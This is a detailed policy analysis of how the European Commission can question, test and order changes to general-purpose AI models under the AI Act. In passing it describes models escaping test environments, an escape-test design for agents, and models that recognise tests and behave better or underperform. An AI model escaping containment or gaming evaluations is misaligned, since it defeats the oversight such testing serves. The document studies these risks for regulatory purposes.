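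The name "simple request" could still cause trouble in a dispute. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent failure, and a company that ignored a request might argue that it took the term in its usual sense, as a request it could decline. A company might also argue that the request is binding, so that it could try to challenge an unreasonable demand in the EU courts before answering. Those courts review acts that have binding legal effects, whatever the authority calls them. Neither argument has come up publicly, and neither will as long as companies keep answering. The Commission could avoid the problem by dropping the word "simple" from its letters to model providers.

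### The scientific panel and its alerts

The Commission's main source of expert opinion from outside the companies is the scientific panel, which it appointed on 1 June 2026. The panel's 60 members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and no more than three may be nationals of the same country. According to the European Commission, most work in universities, and the others in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës of Belgium is vice-chair. Other members include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor whom the AI Office has appointed as its Lead Scientific Adviser.

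Some members also have experience testing models for the companies. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, an organisation that has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. These members may notice warning signs that a request for information would not reveal. But companies often require outside testers to keep what they learn confidential, so a panel member may not be free to pass on something important they know.

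The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert. The European Commission's text of *Article 90* lets the panel issue one if it has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The second ground could apply, for example, when a provider has failed to notify the Commission of a powerful model. "Reason to suspect" is a fairly low bar, so the panel does not have to prove the danger. Under the first ground, however, the risk must be concrete, so a general worry about where the technology is heading would not be enough.

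An alert must name a contact at the provider, describe the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert, and include anything else the panel considers relevant. Because this can be information the panel gathered on its own initiative, an alert is one of the few formal channels that can inform the Commission without the provider's cooperation.

The panel can issue an alert only if at least a simple majority of its members agree. On the plain wording, this means 31 of the 60 members, however many vote. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces this rule from Implementing Regulation 2025/454, which governs the panel. The regulation justifies the threshold by the possible consequences for the provider. The panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure interface, where it can later correct or withdraw the alert.

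The majority rule protects companies from alerts that reflect only one member's personal concern, and it gives an alert more weight. It also makes the procedure slow in an emergency. A member who hears that a model has escaped its test environment would need to convince 30 colleagues, most of whom have full-time jobs elsewhere. The panel may set more specific procedures of its own, and a quick electronic vote would help.

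The Commission does not have to act on an alert. Under Article 90, it "may" use its powers to assess the matter after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states. An alert is also one of the grounds on which the Commission can test a model under Article 92. Because the Commission must inform the Board before it acts, national governments can question it if nothing follows. But Article 90 itself does not oblige the Commission to publish an alert, reply to the panel or explain a decision to do nothing.

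No qualified alert was publicly known as of early December 2026. The Commission's account of the panel's November meeting covers the Office's first enforcement actions but does not mention an alert. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that there had been none, because the panel sends its alerts through a private channel and its members have signed declarations of confidentiality.

The panel has so far mainly given advice. On 9 October, nearly three months after the Hugging Face break-in, Virkkunen convened a special meeting with the panel about models escaping human control. The members also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and how well people can still monitor what models are doing. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen told them about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent organisations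 that evaluate models.

The panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November, was its first in person. AI Office staff briefed the members on enforcement and on the subjects where the Office needed scientific advice. In the afternoon, almost six months after their appointment, the members were still discussing the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic may have improved the November requests, but the Commission still has to rely on the two companies for the answers.

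### Complaints and tips

Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2). They work with the model daily and may notice, for instance, that the provider's documentation does not match the model's behaviour. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) sets out the procedure. The company explains why it qualifies and which of the duties in Articles 53 to 55 it thinks the provider has broken, with enough information for the Commission to assess the claim. It can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The Commission treats complaints confidentially, but the company has to give its name and contact details.

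A complaint only obliges the Commission to examine the information, although it can lead to a request under Article 91. A company may also hesitate to accuse the supplier its own product depends on, even in confidence. It is most likely to complain about missing documentation, which makes its own work slower and more expensive. It has less reason to investigate whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and usually lacks the means.

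Most other people can't use this route. The AI Office runs a separate complaint tool for the public, but it covers AI systems and excludes the duties of model providers under Articles 53 to 55, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. If an escaped agent attacks the servers of a company that builds nothing on the model, that company therefore has no formal complaint procedure under Chapter V. It can still write to the Commission, which can send a request for information without a formal complaint, but it can't expect the treatment that the Commission has promised to complainants.

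People with inside knowledge of a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff, can use the whistleblower tool to report anonymously in any EU language. A secure inbox lets them follow their report's progress and answer questions while staying anonymous. Follow-up questions matter because a first tip is often too vague to act on. The Office has also promised internal procedures to protect whistleblowers' identities.

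An insider's tip may be the best way for the Commission to find out that a provider's assessment of its own model is unsound. An engineer may know that the provider shortened a round of tests to meet a launch date, or that a manager overruled the people who ran them. The documents a provider hands over may not show this, even if they fully answer the Commission's request. After a tip, the Commission can use Article 91 to request a specific test report, and a provider that withholds it risks a fine.

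## Can the Commission test a model itself?

If a provider's answers leave a question open, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to test the model itself and to demand the access it needs. The Act calls these tests evaluations, and none had become public as of early December 2026. The rules are fairly precise about the access a provider must give, but they don't specify how to test the model or how bad a result must be to justify action.

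### When the Commission may run a test

*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. It may evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, if the model is classified as having systemic risk.

The compliance ground covers every general-purpose model, but the Commission must first request information and find the response insufficient. Mondaq points out that an evaluation could follow the August requests on this ground. The Act does not define "insufficient". An evasive answer would surely qualify, and an honest and complete one might too if it shows that the provider never ran the relevant test. The provider could object that the Commission should have asked again before demanding access. EU courts might take that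 objection seriously, because they expect authorities to choose the least burdensome means that will work.

The systemic-risk ground requires no earlier request and no suspicion that the provider broke the law. Article 92 mentions an alert from the scientific panel only as the leading example of a trigger, with the words "in particular", although Christoph describes it as the trigger. An incident report, a whistleblower's message or a news story could therefore be enough, and the Commission does not have to wait for 31 panel members to agree. The model must already be in the systemic-risk class, but most models enter it by passing the computation threshold, without a Commission decision. The Commission would have to designate a model below the threshold, such as ESM3, before it could use this ground.

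On either ground, the Office must first consult the AI Board, but it does not have to follow the Board's view. Article 92 sets no deadline for the consultation. If the Office skipped the consultation, the provider could ask a court to annul the demand for access. Consulting the Board also means that 27 governments learn of the test in advance. One of them may be the provider's own, such as France's if the Office wanted to test a Mistral model.

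The Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests access. Under Article 92, the dialogue covers the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risk, and anything else it does to reduce that risk. The testers can find out which versions of the model exist and which tests the provider has already run, and the provider learns roughly what the evaluation will involve.

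### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 covers access through application programming interfaces (APIs), through which customers' software uses a model, and through other suitable technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural regulation for evaluations and fines, sets out the details. It was adopted on 20 July, less than two weeks before the Commission's powers began. Its Article 2 lists six kinds of access without explaining them, so the uses given here are examples.

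| Kind of access | What testers could do with it |
|---|---|
| APIs | Give the model questions and tasks as a customer would, behind whatever filters the provider applies |
| Internal access | Use versions and tools that the provider keeps for its own staff |
| Source code | Check how the provider's software runs, filters and monitors the model |
| Model weights | Retrain the model to stop refusing requests, or study its internal workings |
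| Hosting infrastructure | See which other systems the model can reach, and what watches it |
| System state during interaction | Pause a session, read or change what the model is working with, and see what it does next |

The Commission can ask for all the access that the provider's own employees have, which often includes a version of the model without the filters that customers face. The regulation does not limit the Commission to that level of access. But the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a demand for a model's weights to check whether its provider had a copyright policy would be hard to defend.

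The Commission has to make the demand by formal decision, which avoids the doubts about the "simple" requests of August. The decision must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum standards for the model's speed and for how many requests it handles at once. These standards matter because a test of an AI agent can involve thousands of calls to the model, and a provider that allowed only a few calls a minute could make the test impossible without refusing access.

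More generally, the provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. That would cover a slow connection, or an automatic system that suspends the testers' account for asking about nerve agents. It is less clear whether it covers the model's own refusals. These are part of what is being tested if the testers want to know how safe the product is as sold, but they obstruct a test of what a thief could do with stolen weights. The decision should state what the Commission is testing, since the provider's duty depends on it.

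The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the testers' access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions might train its next model to pass them, and some questions, such as those about pathogens, may be dangerous to store. But companies use logs to notice when an agent has started to attack something, so a Commission test without them would need its own monitoring.

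The provider must give access without undue delay and within the deadline, or risk a fine. The Commission cannot enter a model provider's data centre to get access itself, because its power to inspect premises covers AI systems and not models. A provider that preferred the fine could therefore block the testing. That could also delay any order to reduce a risk, since the Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious concern.

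### Who does the testing

AI Office staff can test a model themselves, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. Under Article 4 of the procedural regulation, the Commission can publish a call for expressions of interest, keep a list of suitable experts, and later choose from it without a new selection. It can also buy the work through an EU procurement procedure. If it needed experts quickly, it would probably turn to the scientific panel, whose members it can appoint directly.

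Experts must be independent of the companies that build AI. To judge this, the Commission has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It also has to consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Finally, it has to consider the expert's past evaluations for the Commission, presumably because an organisation that depended on Commission contracts might hesitate to tell it that a model was fine.

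The regulation requires the Commission to consider these ties, but none of them automatically disqualifies an evaluator. The people who know how to test the most capable models, such as those at Apollo Research, mostly learned by testing them for the companies. If the Commission treats every recent contract as disqualifying, it loses much of the available skill, and Christoph already describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin. If it is lenient, the provider can complain that the evaluator is not independent.

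Providers can raise such complaints formally, in reasoned observations about the experts appointed to test their model, but they cannot veto an appointment. In response, the Commission may end an appointment if the provider has proved "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also end one if the expert's circumstances change and cast serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

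The expert has to stay independent during the appointment, but neither Article 3 nor Article 4 stops them from joining the provider a month after it ends. Confidentiality rules would still apply, but an expert who hoped for a job at the provider would have a reason to be lenient.

### How an evaluation might run

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on choices the law leaves open. Suppose a company sells a systemic-risk model in the EU. The Commission requests information, and the company reports that the model once escaped from a test environment. The company says it has fixed the cause but sends no test results. The Commission wants to know whether the model still tries to get around its limits when it carries out long tasks on its own as an agent, using tools such as a web browser.

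Suppose the AI Office consults the Board, holds a dialogue with the company, and learns that customers use one version of the model while staff use another with fewer filters. The Commission then adopts a decision demanding both versions, the tools the company's engineers use, and enough capacity for 300 long sessions, all within four weeks. The Commission sets these terms based on what the company told it. If the company is about to replace the customer version and nobody asked about this, the testers will spend months on a version that is soon out of use.

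Next, the AI Office or the experts must design the test, since neither Article 92 nor the procedural regulation prescribes a method. They might build a copy of a small firm's computer network, cut it off from the internet, and give the agent a task that is easiest to finish by breaking one of its instructions. They would leave a few weak points in the network's defences and decide in advance what counts as an attempt to escape the network.

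The test's design can determine its result. If the weak points in the test environment are too obvious, the company can argue that the model treated them as part of the task. If they are too obscure, the model may stay inside only because it lacks the skill to escape. Testers also need practice with the model to get its best performance. The company has had months of practice and the testers have had weeks, so a poor performance by the model may reflect the testers' inexperience.

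Running the test also carries risks. The summer's break-ins happened during tests, and a Commission test of the same behaviour could go wrong in the same way. If the testers ran the model on the company's computers, the Commission would not have to store the weights, but the company would control the test environment. If they moved the model to the Commission's computers, those computers would become a target for thieves.

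Suppose the agent tries to get out in 12 of the 300 sessions, or 4%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 2% and 7%. That is a clear finding, and the company would struggle to explain how it had fixed the problem.

If the model never tries in 300 sessions, the testers still can't confidently rule out a rate just below 1%, because a model with a true rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of producing the same result. If customers start 100,000 sessions a day, a rate of 1% means 1,000 attempts every day. Ten times as many test sessions would let the testers rule out rates ten times lower. These calculations all assume that the test sessions resemble real use.

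The Commission then has to decide what the number means. Articles 2 to 4 of the procedural regulation do not set a pass mark, prescribe a form for the findings or require their publication. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies face the same problem when they assess themselves. They have to decide what "safe" means, what makes a test conclusive and when to stop testing, but they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them.

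Her proposal would also help the Commission in its own tests. If the company had written down beforehand that it would accept an attempted escape in at most one session in 1,000, the testers could measure the model against that standard. Otherwise, the company can respond to a bad result by arguing that its threshold was always higher. The Commission could still find the company's standard too lax, but it would have to give reasons.

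### What the existing tests cover

The Commission could save time by using existing tests. The best-known are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers that developers use to compare models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how well popular benchmarks cover the dangers that the Code of Practice tells providers to assess. The Code lists capabilities (what a model can do, such as finding security flaws) and propensities (how it tends to behave, such as making up facts).

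The researchers went through the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies report. They picked five and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each question with the capabilities and propensities it tests. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions to check the model's labels. Agreement was substantial, at 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

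Coverage was very uneven. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions dealt with the tendency to make up facts and 31.2% with unreliable performance (a question could count under both). Across the whole collection, 31 questions tested the ability to carry out cyberattacks, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five tested autonomy. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

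Prandi and colleagues also grouped the questions by the Code's four systemic risks. Loss of control made up 0.4% of all questions, cyber offence 0.8%, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks 1.7%. Harmful manipulation made up 88.2%, but only because the researchers included questions about made-up facts and bias in that category. Only 642 questions tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

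These numbers partly reflect which benchmarks the researchers chose. Their own survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic report results on SecureBio, a biology benchmark, but it is not among the six. They also left out coding benchmarks, although automating AI research depends heavily on skill at writing software. And they did not look at the specialist tests, often confidential, that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research run for the companies. The study therefore shows that the Commission could learn little about these dangers from the six most convenient question sets, but not that nobody tests for them. A larger set would probably not have helped much, because a multiple-choice exam cannot show whether an agent will break out of a network.

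### Models that behave differently under test

Benchmarks also lose their value once models have seen the answers. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI's training data for GPT-4 included material from two well-known mathematics benchmarks, and they cite research suggesting that many leading models have memorised test questions. The Commission can reduce this problem by writing its own questions and keeping them secret. The need for secrecy is a good reason for its power to switch off logging.

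Secrecy does not help if the model detects that it is being tested. A capable model may notice that the company in its task does not exist, or that the situation looks designed to elicit misconduct, and then behave better than it would with a real customer. It could also perform below its ability, which would make it look less dangerous. Both can happen without the provider intending it, since training that rewards a model for good behaviour in obvious tests can have this effect.

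Testers can respond by making the setting more realistic, for example by using records of real tasks, or by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in actual use. With access to the system state, they can also look for signs that the model has recognised the test, and change details to see whether its behaviour changes. These methods are good reasons to demand more than API access, but none is reliable enough for a clean result to prove that the model is safe.

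Most of the Commission's evaluations will be better at showing that a provider was wrong to call its model safe than at showing that it was right. If the model breaks out of the network once, the testers know that it can and sometimes will, though the provider may still dispute how realistic the test was. If it never does, they know only that it did not do so in these conditions.

### Whether the AI Office has the people

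Reported staff numbers for the unit responsible for the most capable models ranged from 36 to a little over 40 in the summer of 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the figure as 36 on 28 July. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico, gives 37. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) attributes a figure of 38 to a Commission official. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament there were more than 40.

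These differences are small, and 38 is probably the best figure because it came from inside the Commission with a breakdown of the other teams. The official counted 145 people in the whole Office, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance. AFP's October figure for the Office was lower, at around 125, perhaps because it covered different people. Calling the 38 an evaluation unit is a bit misleading, though. According to tportal, the unit also prepared the Code of Practice and talks to most providers of the most advanced models, so only some of its members can be testing a model at any one time.

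Virkkunen said that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That should help with a test like the one above, but less with judging whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work. For that, the Commission would need biologists, from the panel or elsewhere.

The unit had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 until the end of 2025, and Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, filled in. Bertuzzi (2025), of the news service MLex, reported that December that Matthieu Delescluse would get the job and that the Office still had no lead scientific adviser. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in EU telecoms policy, but no direct experience in AI safety. Alessandro Abate has since become lead scientific adviser, and the European Commission says his role includes model testing and evaluation.

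Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That is about four times the size of the present safety unit. The Commission has proposed 38 extra posts for the Office's new enforcement work, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety unit, it would have 76 people, a little under half of Pour Demain's minimum.

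Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that, given the shortage, the Office should concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models and should not wait for a major incident. This seems right for evaluations in particular. The Office can send an information request to 30 companies with little extra work, but each model needs its own test, and a thorough test of one model for one risk could occupy several people for months.

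### The comparison with Britain

The UK government's AI Security Institute already does this kind of work. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025). Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that freedom from much of the usual civil service bureaucracy let it work more like a start-up. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

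The budgets aren't quite comparable, because the AI Office also writes guidance, supports AI companies and enforces the rest of its share of the Act, while the institute concentrates on research and testing. But The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that by May 2026 the British institute had tested Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and no EU authority had been able to. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model without getting access. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, Regnier did not answer directly.

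OpenAI was more forthcoming and offered the Commission access to another model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Regnier could not yet say which part of the EU administration would use it, but he named the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission department that includes the Office as candidates. Anthropic later offered ENISA access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández.

The British institute has no legal power to demand a model. Companies gave it access because they expected something useful from its testers and trusted them with the model. The Commission has since gained the power to demand access, and Virkkunen pointed out before August that access would become mandatory where necessary. But the Commission also needs people who know how to test a model. If the AI Office can't produce findings that a company's engineers take seriously, the company's lawyers will find them easy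 to challenge.

### Test facilities and outside evaluators

In September, the German trade site etailment, citing the technology news service heise, reported that the Commission was working on its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on providers' word. The Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this but gave no details, so it is impossible to judge whether the facilities could hold a frontier model's weights or contain an agent that is good at escaping.

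The European Commission also runs a network of evaluators from research institutions, business and public bodies, which grew out of a December workshop with more than 70 organisations. The network has focused on improving test methods and fitting them to the Act and the Code. This is useful preparation, but it does not give the Office evaluators under contract who could start work on a model at short notice.

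At a workshop in July 2026, the Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring outside evaluators on their skill and independence. It published a report on the workshop in October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the field they are testing, have the skills to assess systemic risk, and be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants were mostly positive but asked for clarification, including on how to score financial independence.

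The scoring system is meant for evaluators whom providers bring in to meet their duties, and the Commission does not have to use it for the experts it appoints under Article 92. But it would be odd for the Commission to hold its own experts to a lower standard. A public scoring system would also help it defend an expert's competence if a provider challenged it.

The Office's next step is a January 2027 workshop, to which the European Commission invited experts in its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November. The workshop is on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period, with access like an employee's to its internal models, systems, staff and documents. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has made a similar proposal to place EU safety teams inside the companies.

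Embedding evaluators in the company would deal with several of the problems in the made-up case. After months there, they would know which version was about to replace the current one and how to get the best performance out of it. They could also see how the model behaves in the company's daily work, where there are fewer signs that it is being tested. Under Article 92, the Commission can already demand access equal to an employee's, but only for an evaluation with a stated purpose, and it has no clear right to stay on afterwards.

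Most of the terms are still open. The Office is asking whether embedded evaluators should have access to internal-only models, training data and incident records, and whether they should get advance notice of new training methods. It is also asking how long they should stay, what they may publish, and on what grounds a company may delay or redact their findings. It has raised the possibility of cooling-off periods, which the rules for experts under Article 92 lack. The answers on publication may matter most to the Commission, because it learns nothing from an evaluator who finds a danger but may not report it.

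## What can the Commission order, and what must it show first?

When the Commission finds a problem, whether through a provider's answers, a tip or its own test, it can request under Article 93 of the AI Act that the provider fix the problem or take the model off the market. No use of Article 93 had become public by early December 2026, and Mätzler's account of 2 December describes only requests for information.

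Article 93 requires an earlier step only for mitigation. On the wording alone, the Commission could go straight from a newspaper report to a request for withdrawal. Christoph nevertheless describes the powers as designed to escalate in sequence. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports an open letter in which three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows up its questions with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines.

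### The three kinds of measure

Under Article 93, the European Commission may request any of these measures only "where necessary and appropriate", and one of them is subject to a further condition.

| Measure | Further condition | Providers it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance steps, point (a) | None stated, but the steps must serve compliance with Article 53 or 54 | All providers of general-purpose models |
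| Mitigation, point (b) | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level | In practice, providers of systemic-risk models |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall, point (c) | None stated | All providers of general-purpose models |

Compliance steps are the mildest measures. If one of the companies the Commission wrote to in August still hasn't published its training summary, the Commission can request that it do so by a set date, without testing the model or showing that it is dangerous. The first use of Article 93 may well be a request of this kind.

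Mitigation means making the model or its use less dangerous, for example by adding safeguards. The Act doesn't define "serious and substantiated concern", but a concern is less than proof, and "substantiated" suggests evidence that someone else could check. In the previous section's made-up test, 12 attempted escapes in 300 sessions would probably be enough, but a tester's impression that the model was evasive would not.

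The concern has to come from an evaluation under Article 92. The British institute's results, the provider's own tests or a break-in can give the Commission a reason to evaluate a systemic-risk model, but the Commission cannot request mitigation based on these alone.

The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall without an evaluation, a finding that the provider broke the law, or a systemic risk. A literal reading of point (c) would let it request the recall of a modest model because the provider had no copyright policy. A court would almost certainly reject that as excessive, but it would have to rely on the words "necessary and appropriate".

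This produces an odd result if, for example, agents built on a model break into the computers of several hospitals. The Commission could request the model's withdrawal the next day, but it could not request an extra safeguard until it had evaluated the model, which might take months. The most practical solution is for the Commission to use its power to "restrict" the model, by asking the provider to offer it in the EU without the ability to act on its own until it has better safeguards. The provider might object that this is really mitigation. That objection would be weak if the Commission only limited what the provider sells, but stronger if it dictated how to change the model.

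Article 93 also doesn't specify what purpose a measure must be necessary for. Recital 164, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, presents the measures as ways to enforce providers' duties, which suggests that the Commission can act only if a breach is at least likely. This may make little difference for a dangerous model, because Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to mitigate systemic risks. A provider that learns of a serious danger and doesn't address it will soon be in breach.

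### Why a request works as an order

The Commission can "request" that a company withdraw a general-purpose AI model from all 27 EU countries. The EU's July 2026 amendments use a stronger word for finished AI systems, giving the AI Office the power to "order" a company to take the necessary measures.

Article 101 makes the request binding. Under the European Commission's text of that article, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. A provider that keeps selling after a clear request would find it hard to argue that its failure to comply was accidental.

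Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission cannot switch the model off itself, and it has no clear power to charge a model provider for each day of delay, although it can do so for AI systems. A provider willing to risk the fine could therefore keep selling the model for some time.

The Act does not say what form a request for measures under Article 93 must take. The European Commission's procedural regulation requires a formal decision when the Commission demands access to a model, but not when it requests measures. Under the regulation, the Commission must weigh all the interests concerned when it sets a deadline, and the provider can ask for more time before the deadline passes if it gives reasons. After the confusion over the "simple" requests of August, the Commission would do well to issue any Article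 93 request as a decision that gives reasons and warns of fines. The provider would then know that it had to comply and that it could go to court.

### The missing Article 55

Point (a) lets the Commission request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the training summary and the authorised representative. It omits Article 55, which sets out the safety duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission can therefore request a missing copyright policy, but it is unclear whether it can request a missing risk assessment.

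No lawyer seems to have published an opinion on this omission as of early December 2026, so the readings that follow are analysis. Christoph writes that the Office can require a provider to comply with its obligations, but does not mention the limit.

On the narrow reading, point (a) covers only Articles 53 and 54. Article 55 opens by imposing its duties "in addition to" those in Articles 53 and 54 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*), so it is hard to argue that a reference to those two articles includes it. Lawmakers also cited Article 55 explicitly in Article 91, which Mondaq notes allows the Commission to request information about compliance with Articles 53 and 55. When they amended much of the Act in July 2026, they left Article 93 unchanged.

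It is easy to tell whether a company has published a summary, but experts can disagree about whether its safety testing reflects the state of the art. Lawmakers may therefore have wanted the Commission to test a model before telling its developer how to make it safer. That would explain why mitigation has its own point with its own condition. It doesn't explain the treatment of incident reports, since the Commission does not need to evaluate a model to see that a company failed to report a break-in.

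The broad reading is that Article 55 was left out by mistake. Under Recital 164, the obligations of providers of general-purpose models should be enforceable through requests for measures, with no exception for Article 55. But a recital can only help to interpret an article, and here the Commission would be using one to add a reference that the article lacks. A court would be especially wary because ignoring a request can lead to a fine, and companies are entitled to know in advance what the authorities can punish.

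The Commission could also use Article 53. A provider's technical documentation has to cover how it tested the model and what its evaluations found, so under point (a) the Commission can request a complete and current file. A provider that ran no serious tests would have to say so in the file, but it wouldn't have to run them.

Suppose a provider released a model after a week of safety testing that didn't cover loss of control, and nothing has gone wrong so far. On the broad reading, the Commission can give the provider two months to do a proper assessment without having to show that the model is dangerous.

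On the narrow reading, the Commission cannot order the company to do the risk assessment. It would have to evaluate the model itself to make up for the company's failure to look for danger, and if its testers found nothing alarming, it could not request mitigation either. It could still impose a fine, because Article 101 covers breaches of any "relevant provisions" of the Act, and the prospect of a second fine might persuade the company to do the assessment. It might even argue for a temporary restriction, on the ground that it has no milder way to get the assessment done. That argument would be awkward in court, since the Commission would be asking to keep a product off the market because of a gap in its own powers.

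The text better supports the narrow reading, and the Commission would take a risk by relying on the broad one. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by adding Article 55 to point (a).

### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

Before it requests a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, as it may before requesting information or access. The provider can't insist on one. The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but each invitation to a dialogue restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, so a provider can't use the dialogue to make the Commission miss its deadline.

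This dialogue can end the case, unlike those that can precede a request for information or access. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers during the dialogue to implement mitigation measures, the Commission may make those commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can offer to change its behaviour and the Commission can close the investigation without formally finding that the company broke the rules.

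This arrangement benefits the Commission, which can obtain mitigation without first carrying out the evaluation that point (b) requires, and perhaps without settling the argument about Article 55. For example, a provider could offer to redo a poor risk assessment. Calling an assessment a mitigation measure requires a generous reading, but the provider that offered it is unlikely to object.

The provider avoids a finding against it and writes the first draft of its own obligations. Because it knows its model far better than the AI Office does, it can offer a commitment that sounds impressive but requires little of it. A promise to block a list of known ways around the model's safeguards could be worthless within weeks if users can easily invent new ones. The Office's technical staff would need to spot such weaknesses before the Commission accepts the offer.

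Article 93 gives the public little chance to contribute, since it doesn't require the Commission to consult outsiders, publish the commitments a provider offers, or explain why it accepted or refused them. For AI systems, the July amendments require the AI Office to publish its decisions on commitments and to give reasons when it rejects an offer.

They also expressly allow a fine when a company breaks a binding commitment about an AI system. Article 101 has no such provision for models. It covers failure to comply with a measure that the Commission "requested", whereas a commitment is offered by the provider. The Commission could argue that its decision turned the offer into a measure. Otherwise it would have to prove the original breach and fine the provider for that.

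Closing a case does not end the matter for good. Under Article 6 of the procedural regulation, the Commission can reopen proceedings it has closed, including in these situations:

- the measures it requested are ineffective;
- the provider has not respected its binding commitments;
- the decision to close rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risks posed by the model have changed significantly.

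Being able to reopen a case because a measure doesn't work is valuable, since a safeguard that passed every test in March may fail against a new kind of attack in June. *Article 75b*, the corresponding rule for commitments on AI systems, does not list ineffectiveness as a ground for reopening, although a "material change" in the facts could cover some of the same cases. Significant changes in risk are also likely to be common because providers alter their models so much after release.

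Article 6 has two flaws. It refers to measures requested under Article 93(3), which deals with commitments, when requests fall under Article 93(1). A court would probably overlook this mistake. The more serious flaw is that Article 6 concerns proceedings the Commission opened with a view to imposing a fine, but a provider may offer commitments before any such proceedings exist. If the provider then breaks them, there are no proceedings to reopen. The Commission would have to open a case after declaring that it had no grounds for one, and would presumably argue that its declaration applied only while the provider kept its commitments.

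### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation also gives the Commission a power that does not appear in the Act's articles on model providers. The Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the provider appears on first look to have broken the Act. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

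On paper, this power fills several gaps in Article 93. It covers infringements of any part of the Act, so a missing risk assessment under Article 55 could count. Because the Commission doesn't need an evaluation or have to consult the AI Board, it can use the power within days. The regulation sets no maximum duration for an interim measure and doesn't require the Commission to open proceedings afterwards, so a temporary order could last a long time.

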